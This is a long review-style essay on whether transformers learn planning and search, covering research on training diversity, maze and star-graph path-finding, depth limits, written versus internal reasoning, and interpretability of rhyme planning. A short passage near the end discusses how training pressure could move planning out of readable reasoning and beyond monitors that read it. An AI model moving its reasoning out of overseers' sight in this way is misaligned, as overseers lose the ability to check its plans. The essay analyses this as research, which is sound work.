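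The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Wurgaft and colleagues accept that when ΔL is close to zero, t* can approach infinity and the network would then keep generalizing however long it trained. The weakest part of their account is the measure of complexity, which they estimate by compressing the code and data for each predictor with ordinary software. This estimate may be quite different from how hard a predictor is to build out of a transformer's weights, which they call a crucial limitation.

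### A race and a storage limit

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found two critical levels of diversity with different causes. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from *K* ten-state Markov chains, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state.

They traced the circuits the networks used. The general circuit is an induction head, which finds earlier occurrences of the current state in the sequence and looks at what followed them. The memorizing circuit averages information from the whole sequence into a list of numbers that identifies the chain, then retrieves that chain's stored probabilities. When they copied this list from a sequence produced by one chain into one produced by another, the network made predictions for the wrong chain.

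The lower critical level was about 94 chains. Below it, the memorizing circuit developed faster early in training and the general circuit never formed. Near 94 chains, some networks soon formed the general circuit and others never did, though they differed only in their random starting weights. To test whether the outcome depended on which circuit was learned faster, the researchers slowed the learning of the general circuit without changing the network's design, and the critical level roughly doubled. When they instead sped up memorization by giving the network the identity of each chain, the level rose about tenfold.

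The upper critical level was about 7,000 chains. Between the two levels, networks generalized for a while and then memorized. The generalizing phase lengthened roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains, so it should last four times as long with 6,000 chains as with 5,000. Above 7,000, the network apparently cannot store and retrieve so many chains and should keep generalizing indefinitely, though no finite run can confirm that directly. Another estimate, based on how many chains the networks had memorized, put the limit nearer 5,000. Experiments with a simplified network traced the bottleneck mainly to the part that turns the chain's identity into probabilities, since removing one layer there cut the limit by a factor of ten.

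Both earlier groups could therefore be partly right. A network trained on data with diversity between the two levels will eventually memorize, as Wurgaft and colleagues predict, but one trained above the upper level may never memorize.

The general circuit took about the same time to form whatever the number of chains, and diversity helped it by slowing the competing circuit. This matters for planning because a search procedure is probably slower to learn than an induction head, so it might need much more diverse training to form first. And because outcomes near the critical level of diversity depend on the random starting weights, an experiment with one network per level could easily mislead.

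### When variety makes a shortcut fail

*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) derives a condition under which training produces a general mechanism rather than a shortcut. In the paper's task, a trigger word appears twice, and the network has to repeat the word that followed the trigger's first appearance. In every training sequence, the number of filler words before the first trigger equals the number between the answer and the second trigger. If there are three in each place, the second trigger is word 9 and the answer is always word 5.

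A network can therefore succeed by learning "from word 9, copy word 5". An induction head also works, because it looks for the earlier trigger. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed the spacing. With two filler words before the first trigger and four after the answer, the second trigger is still word 9 but the answer is now word 4, so the shortcut fails and the induction head still works.

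Let *q(ℓ)* be the proportion of training sequences with *ℓ* filler words in each place. The condition uses the ratio

R = max[q(ℓ)/ℓ] / Σ[q(ℓ)/ℓ].

Kawata and colleagues proved that, in their simplified setting, the network generalizes to every spacing if *R* is below a threshold proportional to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of different trigger words. They also proved that it fails on some spacings if *R* is above another threshold of the same order. They don't give exact constants for the thresholds, but the ratio *R* is easy to calculate.

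| Filler lengths in training | R |
|---|---|
| Always 3 | 1 |
| 3 to 8, equally common | 0.27 |
| 13 to 18, equally common | 0.20 |
| 3 to 8, longer ones proportionally more common | 0.17 |

For the second row, the equal proportions cancel, so the ratio is the largest term, 1/3, divided by the sum 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/8, which is about 1.22. This gives 0.27. More variety lowers the ratio, but so does a shift to longer sequences, because each length counts in proportion to 1/*ℓ*. Counting the different lengths would miss the effect of that shift.

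The condition exists because each length strengthens a different positional shortcut, while all lengths strengthen the same induction head. Several trigger words divide the induction signal among them, which makes the condition harder to meet. The calculation is similar to the earlier one with local tricks and a general strategy, but here the result comes from the gradient.

The proof covers a one-layer transformer trained with a single large step on each of its two weight matrices. The transformer's input already includes the identity of the previous word. The researchers saw the same trend in a three-layer transformer with ordinary training, but the transition was less sharp.

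### Random walks, shortest paths and forks

The content of the training data can matter as much as its variety. In Vafa and colleagues' Manhattan experiments, networks trained on random walks handled detours far better than networks trained on shortest routes. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison and also examines the networks' internals.

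The researchers trained GPT-2-style transformers on a million four-by-four grids, each with new random names for its squares. One network learned to continue random walks of 120 steps. Another was given a walk that visited every square exactly once, then had to write a shortest path between two given squares. The researchers also trained a copy of the second network further, replacing the complete tour with random walks of 10 to 50 steps.

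The random-walk network used a heuristic when it had little information. After two or three steps, it strongly favoured going back the way it had come, which is always legal. Its accuracy fell to 71 per cent after about 11 steps, as it relied less on this rule, then recovered to more than 96 per cent beyond 30 steps. By then it had apparently built a map. A linear probe could recover each square's coordinates from the network's middle layers. From layer 8 onwards, the researchers could delete the activations for all earlier direction words without affecting the network's ability to complete a loop.

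The shortest-path networks depended on the direction words in all 12 layers. The original network solved every problem of the kind it had trained on, but only 3.6 per cent of problems that required crossing a five-by-five grid from edge to edge. Further training on random walks raised this to 78 per cent. The network still depended on the direction words, so the extra data seems to have improved its existing method without replacing it.

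The study is good evidence that training on random walks can produce a map, but it doesn't show that exploration teaches planning or that practice at planning fails to teach it. The random-walk network only had to name a legal next step, which requires no goal and no comparison of routes. Its 98.3 per cent accuracy on five-by-five grids is for this much easier task. The networks also differed in how long they trained and how much of each sequence counted towards the loss.

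An earlier paper, *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023), compared transformers trained on mazes with and without forks. The transformers received each maze as a shuffled list of connections between squares and output the shortest path. In a maze without forks, only the first step involves a choice, after which the network just has to follow the corridor.

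On mazes with forks, the network trained with forks wrote an exactly correct path 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for the network trained without them. The network trained without forks still reached the target in 94.5 per cent of mazes, often by going through walls. In the network trained with forks, probes could reconstruct most of the maze from a single token's activations in an early layer. In the other network, Ivanitskiy and colleagues found an attention head that picks out squares one step from the current one.

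Forks should matter for planning, since paths without them don't require comparing routes. But this comparison can't isolate their effect, because the network trained on forks was also eight times larger. The internal evidence concerns maps and path-following, and the researchers left causal tests of the attention heads for later work.

### Working out the route before the question arrives

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained three-layer transformers on tasks that seem to call for planning. Each network received a record of an agent exploring an unfamiliar environment, followed by the agent's current location, and had to give the best next move towards a reward. They trained each network to match the correct move in many environments, then tested it in new ones where every location looked different. Some networks trained on open five-by-five grids and others on tree-shaped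 mazes.

On the grids, the networks usually needed only one encounter with the reward in the record to perform almost perfectly. In more than 60 per cent of tests, the network took a shortcut that the exploring agent had not taken, compared with 2 per cent expected from random choices. From behaviour alone, this looks very much like planning.

At the moment of decision, Fang and Rajan blocked the network's access to its memories of the steps between its location and the reward, and it still chose correctly. It would have needed those memories to plan a path at that moment. The network also didn't seem to rely on a learned value for each location, as a standard habit-like method would. In the tree mazes, Fang and Rajan could read such values accurately only within two or three steps of the reward.

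On the grids, the network turned its memories into coordinates, calculated the angle from its location to the reward and moved in that direction. This is essentially the local rule of stepping towards the goal, combined with a learned map. It works well on an open grid but would lead the network into the dead end of the blocked maze.

The tree mazes produced something closer to a plan. The test maze had 127 locations. At six of them, all on the path from the root to the reward, the agent has to choose the right branch. At nearly all the others, the right move was to go back towards the root. As the network processed the record, it marked the memories that lay on the path to the reward, apparently working outwards from the reward. To choose a move, it looked for a marked memory of its current location. If it found one, it took the branch leading to the reward, and otherwise it went back towards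 the root. The researchers tested this by letting the last layer use only memories of the current location. The choice stayed correct when those memories were on the marked path and got worse when they were not.

Fang and Rajan conclude that the method fits neither standard planning nor standard learning of values. One could also call it early planning, because the network works out part of the route before it knows where it will start, stores the result and looks it up later. A test that examines only the moment of decision would miss this. But the finding is not evidence of search, because a tree contains just one path from the root to the reward and the network never has to compare alternatives.

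### What replaces the memorized answers

Most of these experiments show a general rule replacing memorized answers, and in the small transformers that rule involves no future actions. The experiments support one part of Hubinger and colleagues' argument, that storing separate answers becomes less worthwhile as the number of problems grows. The replacement depends on the task. On open grids, where heading towards the goal always works, diverse training produced a way of doing that. Adding more open grids would not favour search, and neither would adding more mazes if following the wall solved them all.

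None of these studies varied the number of training problems and also tested for plans inside a network that has to choose between routes. Sokoban would be a good place to do both, because Guez and colleagues published their levels and Bush and colleagues have shown how to read and change a DRC agent's plans. Researchers could train several agents at each of three training-set sizes (1,000, 10,000 and 900,000 levels), then block each agent's planned route on a new level. If diversity favours search, agents trained on more levels should more often plan another route and follow it. If it only favours better rules, they might solve more levels without replanning more often.

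## Experiments that vary planning depth and available computation

Planning depth is the number of successive steps a network must work out before it can choose its first action correctly. Researchers use a much simpler task than Sokoban to vary planning depth separately from the number of training problems.

### A star with three branches

A star graph has one node in the centre and several branches of equal length. In this example the centre is node 5, and each row is a branch.

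| Centre | First node | Second node | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| 5 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

The network receives this graph as a shuffled list of connections (7–4, 5–3, 2–9, 1–7, 5–8, 6–0, 3–6, 5–1, 8–2), followed by the start node, 5, and the goal node, 4. It has to output the first node after 5 on the path to 4.

In the list, the centre connects to 8, 1 and 3. Each of these has exactly one onward connection, so a network that uses only local features can't tell which to choose and will be right one time in three. Following the branches outwards works only if the network keeps track of them until it knows which one reaches 4. Working back from the goal is the only method that follows a single path without any choices. Node 4 appears only in 7–4, the other connection containing 7 is 1–7, and 1 connects to the centre, so the answer is 1.

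Every new graph has new names in a new order, so stored answers are useless. The depth of a star graph here means the number of nodes in each branch, not counting the centre. The example has a depth of three, and each extra node per branch adds one lookup. At a depth of two, a network can answer by naming the node connected to the goal.

### How next-token training hides the first step

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, trained networks to write out the whole route (5, 1, 7, 4 in the example). They used a small transformer trained from scratch, the pretrained language model GPT-2 large, and Mamba, a recurrent design. The networks learned up to 200,000 training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs of exactly the same shape, they picked the right branch about as often as random guessing would.

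Next-token training explains much of this failure. When the network has to predict 7, its input already includes the correct 5 and 1, so it only needs to find the connection that leads on from 1 and copy the number at the other end. The same rule gives 4 after 7. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

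The rule doesn't work for the node after the centre, which has several onward connections. Once the network has mastered the rule, it makes no more errors on the later nodes, so it can learn only from the first choice, which depends on the whole chain of lookups. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that learning such a chain from its final result alone can take exponentially long. Suppose each lookup could be any of ten simple operations, of which one is right. A chain of three has 1,000 versions and a chain of ten has ten billion. All but one do no better than guessing, so the error doesn't fall as a version gets closer to the right one.

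Their tests support this account. When they supplied a random neighbour of the centre as the first node, the networks nearly always followed that branch to its end, whether or not the goal was there. Even networks trained from scratch learned the task when asked for the route in reverse (4, 7, 1, 5), because each node can then be found from the one before with a single lookup.

Researchers also tried hiding the correct answer behind placeholder tokens during training, so that the network had to predict every node from the graph alone. Most networks could not fit even the training graphs this way, but on some easier graphs, networks learned the whole task, getting the nodes nearest the goal right first. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) counts this as further evidence that showing the answer during training causes the failure, although the method did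 not work consistently.

### Finding a procedure and carrying it out

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) removed the shortcut by asking only for the first node. They also trained each model on a single depth, so it could not learn from easier problems. They counted a model as able to plan at a given depth if it clearly beat guessing for at least one of five branch counts, ranging from two to ten.

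| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million weights | 100,000 graphs, from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 graphs | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 graphs | 4 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 graphs | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 graphs | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 graphs | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

All the models had to answer without writing any reasoning. Scale helped much more with the number of branches than with depth. Qwen 2.5-7B solved graphs with ten branches, which the small transformer could not, but neither model got past a depth of three.

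The small transformer's success at a depth of three is compatible with the complete failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan reported. The smallest graphs that *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* mentions in describing their failure have branches of five nodes, counting the centre, which is a depth of four. The small transformer also failed at that depth, even without the Clever Hans shortcut, so removing the shortcut doesn't remove the difficulty of learning a chain of lookups from its last link.

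Training went through two stages. The small transformer first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, a local heuristic no better than guessing a branch. It then either jumped abruptly to nearly perfect accuracy or started memorizing, with its error still falling on training graphs but rising on new ones. With ten branches it didn't complete even the first stage. The fine-tuned language models followed the same pattern and failed only in the second stage. Greater depth thus led to memorization instead of more planning.

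A shortage of layers doesn't explain the failure. The small transformer has eight, which is plenty for the three lookups that a depth of four requires, and versions with 16 or 32 layers also failed. Where it succeeded with four or five branches, it attended to the goal in early layers and moved back towards the centre in later ones. Xu and colleagues did not intervene on the attention, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that the model worked backwards from the goal.

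Models fine-tuned on graphs of depth six, seven or eight did no better than guessing, but models fine-tuned only on depth five still beat guessing at depth eight (or nine for GPT-4o, as one passage of the paper implies). The models could therefore carry out a longer procedure than they could discover in training. On graphs deeper than those in its training, 95 per cent of Qwen 2.5-7B's errors were nodes on the correct branch but too far from the centre. A model that works back from the goal and runs out of steps would make this mistake.

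The exact limits are less certain. At a depth of five, Qwen 3-32B succeeded with four and five branches but failed with two, three and ten, although graphs with two branches are smaller. These results look more like training sometimes failing to find a procedure than like a hard limit. GPT-4o did better than chance at a depth of four before any fine-tuning, so its 100 training graphs may have mostly brought out something it had learned earlier. The figure for GPT-5.4 is a lower bound on what it could discover, because Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune it.

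### Mixing shallow and deep problems

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), a transformer with only six layers searched up to 20 steps ahead. The graphs were more general than star graphs, with up to 41 nodes, one-way connections, and branches that could split and rejoin. The network again had to name the next node on a path to the goal. The researchers measure difficulty by "lookahead", the number of steps a network must search to tell the right branch from the wrong ones, which for a star graph equals its depth.

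They trained on three kinds of graph. The first had random connections, which rarely require a lookahead above two. The second was star graphs whose branches varied in number and length. The third was a "balanced" set in which every lookahead was equally common and the graphs were built so that simple heuristics would not help. The table gives the share of correct answers on new graphs.

| Training graphs | Random graphs | Star graphs | Lookahead 4 | Lookahead 5 | Lookahead 12 | Lookahead 16 | Lookahead 20 |
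|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Star, mixed lengths | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Balanced, up to 20 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Balanced, up to 12 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.49 |

With 41 nodes, a lookahead of 20 leaves room for exactly two branches, so an accuracy of 0.49 is no better than guessing. The network trained on random graphs scored almost perfectly on other random graphs but failed at a lookahead of five. Its training set of 883 million graphs included problems of that depth, but too few. A training set drawn from ordinary situations could easily have the same flaw, and a network trained on it could score well on average while looking only a few steps ahead.

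Xu and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results to the mixture of depths. Each additional level of depth requires one more round of the same operation, so a network that can already do two lookups needs to learn only one more. If each lookup has ten possible operations, learning four lookups one at a time means searching 40 possibilities, while learning all four at once means searching 10,000. Shallow problems therefore let the network learn search through steady improvement, which Hubinger and colleagues feared might not be possible.

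Comparing the papers doesn't isolate this effect, however. Saparov and colleagues used more than 8,000 times as many graphs as Xu and colleagues gave their small transformer. Saparov and colleagues' network could also use information from anywhere in the input at every position, unlike an ordinary language model. Training one network on a single depth and an identical one on a mixture of depths, with equal numbers of graphs, would show how much the mixture contributes.

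*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that shallow problems can be enough for reinforcement learning. The agent explores a hidden tree in which every junction has *k* branches. At each step it learns only the name of its current node and whether that node is a junction, a dead end or the goal. It can go down a branch or back up. It earns a reward only at the goal, and the attempt ends if it makes an illegal move, such as trying the same branch twice.

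Training first on trees one level deep and then on trees two levels deep produces depth-first search. The agent goes down an untried branch and backs up when it reaches a dead end or has tried every branch at a junction. One attention head tracks which branches have been tried, and another responds to dead ends.

If the agent trains only on one-level trees, its success rate on trees with *l* levels falls roughly as 1/k^(l−1), where *k* is the number of branches at each junction. That is about one in nine for three levels and three branches. The agent can back out of a dead end, but it hasn't learned to leave a junction where every branch has failed. Training on two-level trees teaches it this, and deeper trees require nothing new. After both stages, the agent finds the goal with a probability as close to 1 as desired on trees of any depth up to a chosen maximum *L*, although the number of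 training steps in the proof grows as k^L. In simulations with three branches, the trained agent also handled trees three and four levels deep.

The proof applies to a simplified transformer with two attention heads and most of its weights frozen for the second stage. The agent also searches by moving through the tree and consulting the record of its moves, so it doesn't have to plan within a single run of the network. The result supports the argument for starting with shallow problems, but it doesn't show whether the same training would produce search in the activations.

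### How far a fixed number of layers can reach

Saparov and colleagues found that their six-layer network can look 20 steps ahead because its search advances by more than one step per layer. At each node's position in the input, the network stores the set of nodes reachable from that node, and each layer merges these sets.

In a chain of nodes numbered 1 to 9, the first layer adds node 2 to the set stored at node 1's position, and the other positions likewise add their neighbours. In the second layer, node 1 adds the set stored at node 2 and so reaches node 3. In the third, it adds the set at node 3, which already extends to node 5, and in the fourth it adds the set at node 5 and reaches node 9. After *n* layers, a node's set can extend 2^(n−1) steps, so a path of length *L* needs 1 + log₂ L layers, rounded up.

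| Path length | Layers at one step per layer | Layers when the reach doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 20 | 20 | 6 |
| 100 | 100 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 11 |

To check that the network works this way, the researchers altered its attention weights one at a time and recorded which changes affected the answer. They then looked for an unbroken chain of merges along the path from start to goal. In the network trained on all lookaheads, they found one in 92 to 99 per cent of test graphs, depending on the lookahead, compared with at most 5 per cent in an untrained network.

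The trained network doesn't always merge the largest sets available, because its training graphs never required it to. This also explains why the network trained on lookaheads up to 12 handled lookaheads of 13 and 14 but not 20.

The procedure can reasonably be called search because it works on almost any graph and follows many branches at once. It is less clearly planning, because a set of reachable nodes doesn't record the order in which to visit them, and the network can predict the right next node without forming a complete route. The doubling also requires every connection to be in the input. A Sokoban board doesn't list the positions that each push leads to, so a network has much less to merge.

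Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on the balanced training set from 14 random starting points for each maximum graph size, up to 50 nodes. The share that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. For graphs of up to 31 nodes, they also compared networks with between 0.9 and 60.4 million weights. The larger networks reached mediocre performance sooner but did not learn the full solution any faster. They conclude that scale alone is unlikely to produce robust search, though they allow that it might emerge in much larger models.

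The number of layers can also affect which solution training selects. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained networks to say whether a path connects two nodes. In their simplified transformer, each layer can triple the distance over which a node has information. If each node has information about everything within *r* steps, attention can link two nodes whose neighbourhoods overlap, which may be 2*r* steps apart, and then copy in the other node's neighbourhood, which extends *r* steps further. The researchers proved that *L* layers can handle every graph with paths of up to 3^L steps, and that with non-negative weights they can't handle every graph with longer ones. The networks they trained were reliable up to 9 steps with two layers and 27 with three.

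Training on graphs with paths beyond this limit pushes the network towards a heuristic. The network can't trace such long paths, but it can still lower its training error by predicting that two nodes with many connections are likely to be linked. A standard two-layer transformer trained on random 20-node graphs was nearly perfect on new random graphs of the same kind, but it failed almost completely on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, even though no path in those chains exceeds nine steps. When Ye and colleagues removed the training graphs with paths longer than nine steps, the same kind of network generalized to the chains.

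A small proportion of overlong paths did no harm, and leaving out the longest paths that a network could handle made it generalize worse. The best training set therefore includes paths up to the longest the network can handle, and few longer ones. A task that requires more steps than the network can perform favours whatever shortcut is available, so making a task more demanding does not always favour planning. The networks in these experiments answered a yes-or-no question instead of choosing a move, but the same pressure should exist wherever training partly rewards a heuristic.

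### When a stored map removes the depth

Star graphs become easy when the graph never changes. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained each transformer on a single star graph, with as many as 50,000 nodes, and never put the graph in the prompt. The networks had to memorize its connections one by one, and they also learned the first step towards the ends of three quarters of the branches. When tested on the first step for the remaining branches, they did far better than guessing, and on some graphs they were always right. Some of the branches were ten steps long.

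If the network had stored the connections as a lookup table, this would require the same long chain of lookups that networks fail at when the graph is in the prompt. The researchers found that it had instead given related nodes similar embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the network. Suppose that in the three-branch example the goal, 4, has the embedding (0, 2) and the candidates 8, 1 and 3 have (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Multiplying each candidate's numbers by the matching numbers for the goal and adding the results gives scores of 0, 2 and 0, so a single comparison identifies node 1.

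Such a map formed even when the networks learned only individual connections and never practised finding paths. The map took about 100 training steps to develop on a tiny graph, while a lookup table took only two. Noroozizadeh and colleagues ruled out several obvious explanations for why training still builds the map, including that the networks lacked room for a table. When they froze the embeddings so that no map could form, the networks failed to learn the path-finding task.

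At run time, the network only has to choose the neighbour of the centre that most resembles the goal. This heuristic, like heading towards a goal on an open grid, works because training has already arranged the nodes by branch. A problem whose solution takes ten steps can therefore require almost no depth of computation. For the same reason, good route-finding in a fixed environment is weak evidence of planning, however long the routes are. When each prompt contains a new graph, the network has no such learned arrangement to use.

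### Repeating the computation or writing it out

A network can get more computation steps by running the same layers again, as the DRC does before each move in Sokoban. Saparov and colleagues suggest that looped transformers, which also reuse their layers, might learn to search more easily, but they did not test this. Extra steps become useful once training has found a procedure worth repeating, and recurrence does not guarantee that it will. Mamba, which is recurrent, learned the same shortcut on star graphs as the transformers did.

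Language models can also get more steps of computation by writing out intermediate steps. If a model writes "4, 7, 1" before answering, each run needs only one lookup, and the next run can read the result from the text. Xu and colleagues tested this by training models to write out the path backwards from the goal. The language models learned the task within about 20 training updates, even with branches of 20 nodes, and solved nearly all new graphs. The small transformer also succeeded with 20 nodes per branch, except when there were ten branches.

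Every training example in this control demonstrated the right procedure, so the models didn't have to discover it. The result shows that they can carry out a long search in writing, and that the task is easy once a model knows to start from the goal. The earlier failures come mainly from having to find the procedure without guidance on the intermediate steps.

Writing out a search step by step doesn't remove every difficulty. Saparov and colleagues trained transformers to continue a written depth-first search one node at a time. Three layers were enough, but the networks still had more trouble as the graphs grew, and larger networks did not learn the task with less computation. In *Transformers in the Dark* (Kim, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), an outside program showed a model the available branches of a tree and gave a rough score for each node the model visited. Without special training, Qwen3-8B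 chose where to look next about as well as random selection, and it did worse with its reasoning mode on. Training on examples of search improved it considerably.

Writing out their reasoning can greatly affect how well current language models perform. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave models pictures of 100 mazes and varied how much reasoning they could write before answering.

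| Model | No written reasoning | Low | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 85 | 91 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 92 | 96 |

The models typically turned the picture into a text grid and tried paths step by step, and they went back to this method even when the prompt told them not to. Without reasoning, both GPT models still solved all eight of the empty or nearly empty mazes, which suggests that misreading the image does not fully explain their low scores. Misreading does account for many failures of some other models in the test. Of 15 mazes with walls on a quarter of the squares, GPT-5.5 solved two without reasoning and all 15 when it could write a little. Even with written search, GPT-5.5 at medium effort solved only four of ten 20 by 20 mazes, sometimes running out of tokens.

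A model that can write out its steps has much less to gain from planning internally. In the star graph, writing already earns full reward with one lookup per run, so learning to do all the lookups in a single run would not increase the reward. Training will strengthen the written method first because it is far easier to find. Xu and colleagues consider this encouraging for people who monitor models by reading their reasoning, because a model that can't plan deeply in its activations has to write out complex plans. However, their evidence comes from graphs with no useful local cues, and a model might manage longer plans internally where partial progress also earns reward.

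The pressure to plan internally returns when writing out steps is penalized or impossible. A penalty for long answers, like the time penalties in theories of learned search, rewards a model for doing more in each run. By then the model already has a procedure to compress. Xu and colleagues demonstrated this by teaching their small transformer to write the whole backward path, then removing the written nodes one at a time, starting from the goal, until it had to answer directly. With two branches, it could then solve graphs six nodes deep without writing anything, twice the depth it had reached without this training. With three or more branches it still failed at a depth of four, so the small network's capacity also limited how much of the written procedure it could internalize.

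## Language models that choose later words in advance

Ordinary text contains small planning problems too. A writer who puts *an* before a noun has already ruled out most nouns, and the second line of a couplet has to rhyme with the first. A language model could choose the later word first and then write words that lead to it, or it could keep writing whatever is likely to come next and choose the noun or rhyme only when it gets there.

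### Why next-token training can reward preparation

Training can lead a model to compute information that doesn't help predict the next token, even though each predicted token is scored separately. Attention lets later positions use the activations of earlier ones, so when the model makes an error at token 20, gradient descent also adjusts the computations at tokens 1 to 19 that contributed to it.

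*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why a model's activations might contain information about later tokens. In "pre-caching", the model computes something because it will help with later tokens, even if it is irrelevant to the present one. Under the "breadcrumbs" hypothesis, whatever helps most with the present token also happens to help with later ones.

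"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" uses "myopic" training to test whether a model computes information specifically for later positions, called pre-caching, or whether later positions only reuse what was computed for the current one. Let ℓ(j) be the error at position *j*, and θ(i) the weights as used at position *i*. Ordinary training adds up the gradients of ℓ(j) with respect to θ(i) for every *j* from *i* onwards, while myopic training keeps only the terms where *j* equals *i*. Later positions can still use earlier activations, but their errors no longer influence how the model computes those activations. If a myopic model performs worse than an ordinary one, the difference measures how much pre-caching helped.

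The first test was an artificial task in which a transformer receives a random number *x* and a coin flip at every position. On tails it has to repeat *x*. On heads it has to output the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a two-layer network, but it can compute one at each position and add them up when heads appears. The ordinary network learned to do this. Probes found sin(10x) at the position of *x* itself, although the correct output there never depends on that value. This happened even when heads came up once in a hundred positions, so that about 90 per cent of the sines went unused. In that case, the ordinary network's error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for always answering zero.

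Ordinary text gave a much smaller difference. A GPT-2 model with 124 million weights reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier positions reached 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of context. Breadcrumbs therefore seem to explain most of what a model this small carries forward.

The gap grew with size in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. However, Wu and colleagues started these runs from ordinarily trained models, so part of the gap may reflect how much each model had to unlearn.

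*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) adds a third source of such information. Every position uses the same weights, so a feature that training strengthens at positions where it is useful can also appear where it isn't. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a transformer design that reduces the competition between predicting the next token and preparing for later ones. The design makes each prediction in a dedicated slot, which leaves the activations at the input tokens freer to support later predictions.

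The artificial task shows that next-token training can reward a network for computing values before it needs them, at least when a single run has too few layers to do all the work at the last moment. But pre-caching is much broader than planning. The stored sines don't represent a future output, and the network doesn't use them to choose between actions.

### The carrot and the rabbit

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a case where a language model prepared for a particular later word. They gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

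The researchers examined the model with a transcoder, an auxiliary network that translates activations into features, each ideally representing one concept. Features for *rabbit* and *habit* were both active at the newline, the token that separates the two lines, before the model had written any of the second line. Nainani and colleagues recount that when the *rabbit* features were suppressed, the model ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". The words before the rhyme also changed, so the representation had influenced them as well as the rhyme itself.

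*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) summarizes the other results. Changing the features for a planned word affected the rhyme only when the researchers did it at the newline. In a sample of 25 poems, they inserted features for a word they chose, and that word appeared in the model's line 70 per cent of the time. But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied. The transcoder may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

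This is good causal evidence, but it comes from a few examples in a model whose weights are not public. Other researchers have therefore looked for the same behaviour in open models.

### *An* before *accountant*

Hanna and Ameisen tested their definition of planning on five Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. In the main task, the model must continue sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is" with the right article. Since *a* is more common than *an* in English and in their examples, a model that doesn't plan ahead should favour *a*.

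All five models got more than 80 per cent of the *a* sentences right, but only the largest did as well on *an*. The two smallest always answered *a*, and the other two fell in between. The models had similar trouble with verbs. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the smaller ones could work out that one dog remained, but they did not use that result to choose the verb just before the number, so they produced phrases like "there are 1 dog".

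In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for *accountant* were active at the word *is*, and they activated other features that raise the score of *an*. Setting the *accountant* features to zero made the model less likely to choose *an* in sentences it had completed correctly. Multiplying them by five made *an* much more likely in sentences it had completed incorrectly. Amplifying random features didn't help. Neither change to the *accountant* features had much effect on sentences that needed *a*, which the model tends to produce anyway.

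The features for *accountant* raise the score of *an* mostly through separate features for articles, rather than directly, as a simpler explanation would have it. When Hanna and Ameisen amplified the *accountant* features again while freezing all the others, the effect was much weaker, and it harmed performance as often as it helped. The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, which would require no plan. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1", where the same kind of mechanism appears.

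Amplification also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Far fewer planning features were active when these models failed on an *an* sentence than when they succeeded. The smaller models therefore have the beginnings of the mechanism found at 14 billion weights but don't activate it reliably.

### Rhymes that arrive late

The noun in these sentences is only two words away, while planning a rhyme requires looking further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen gave the same models 985 first lines of couplets. The largest model found an exact rhyme about 60 per cent of the time, but it showed little sign of planning the rhyme when it began most second lines. Near the end of the line, features that mark an approaching line ending directed attention back to the end of the first line. This brought forward the sound needed for the rhyme, such as "-ayed", and the model chose a word like *laid*.

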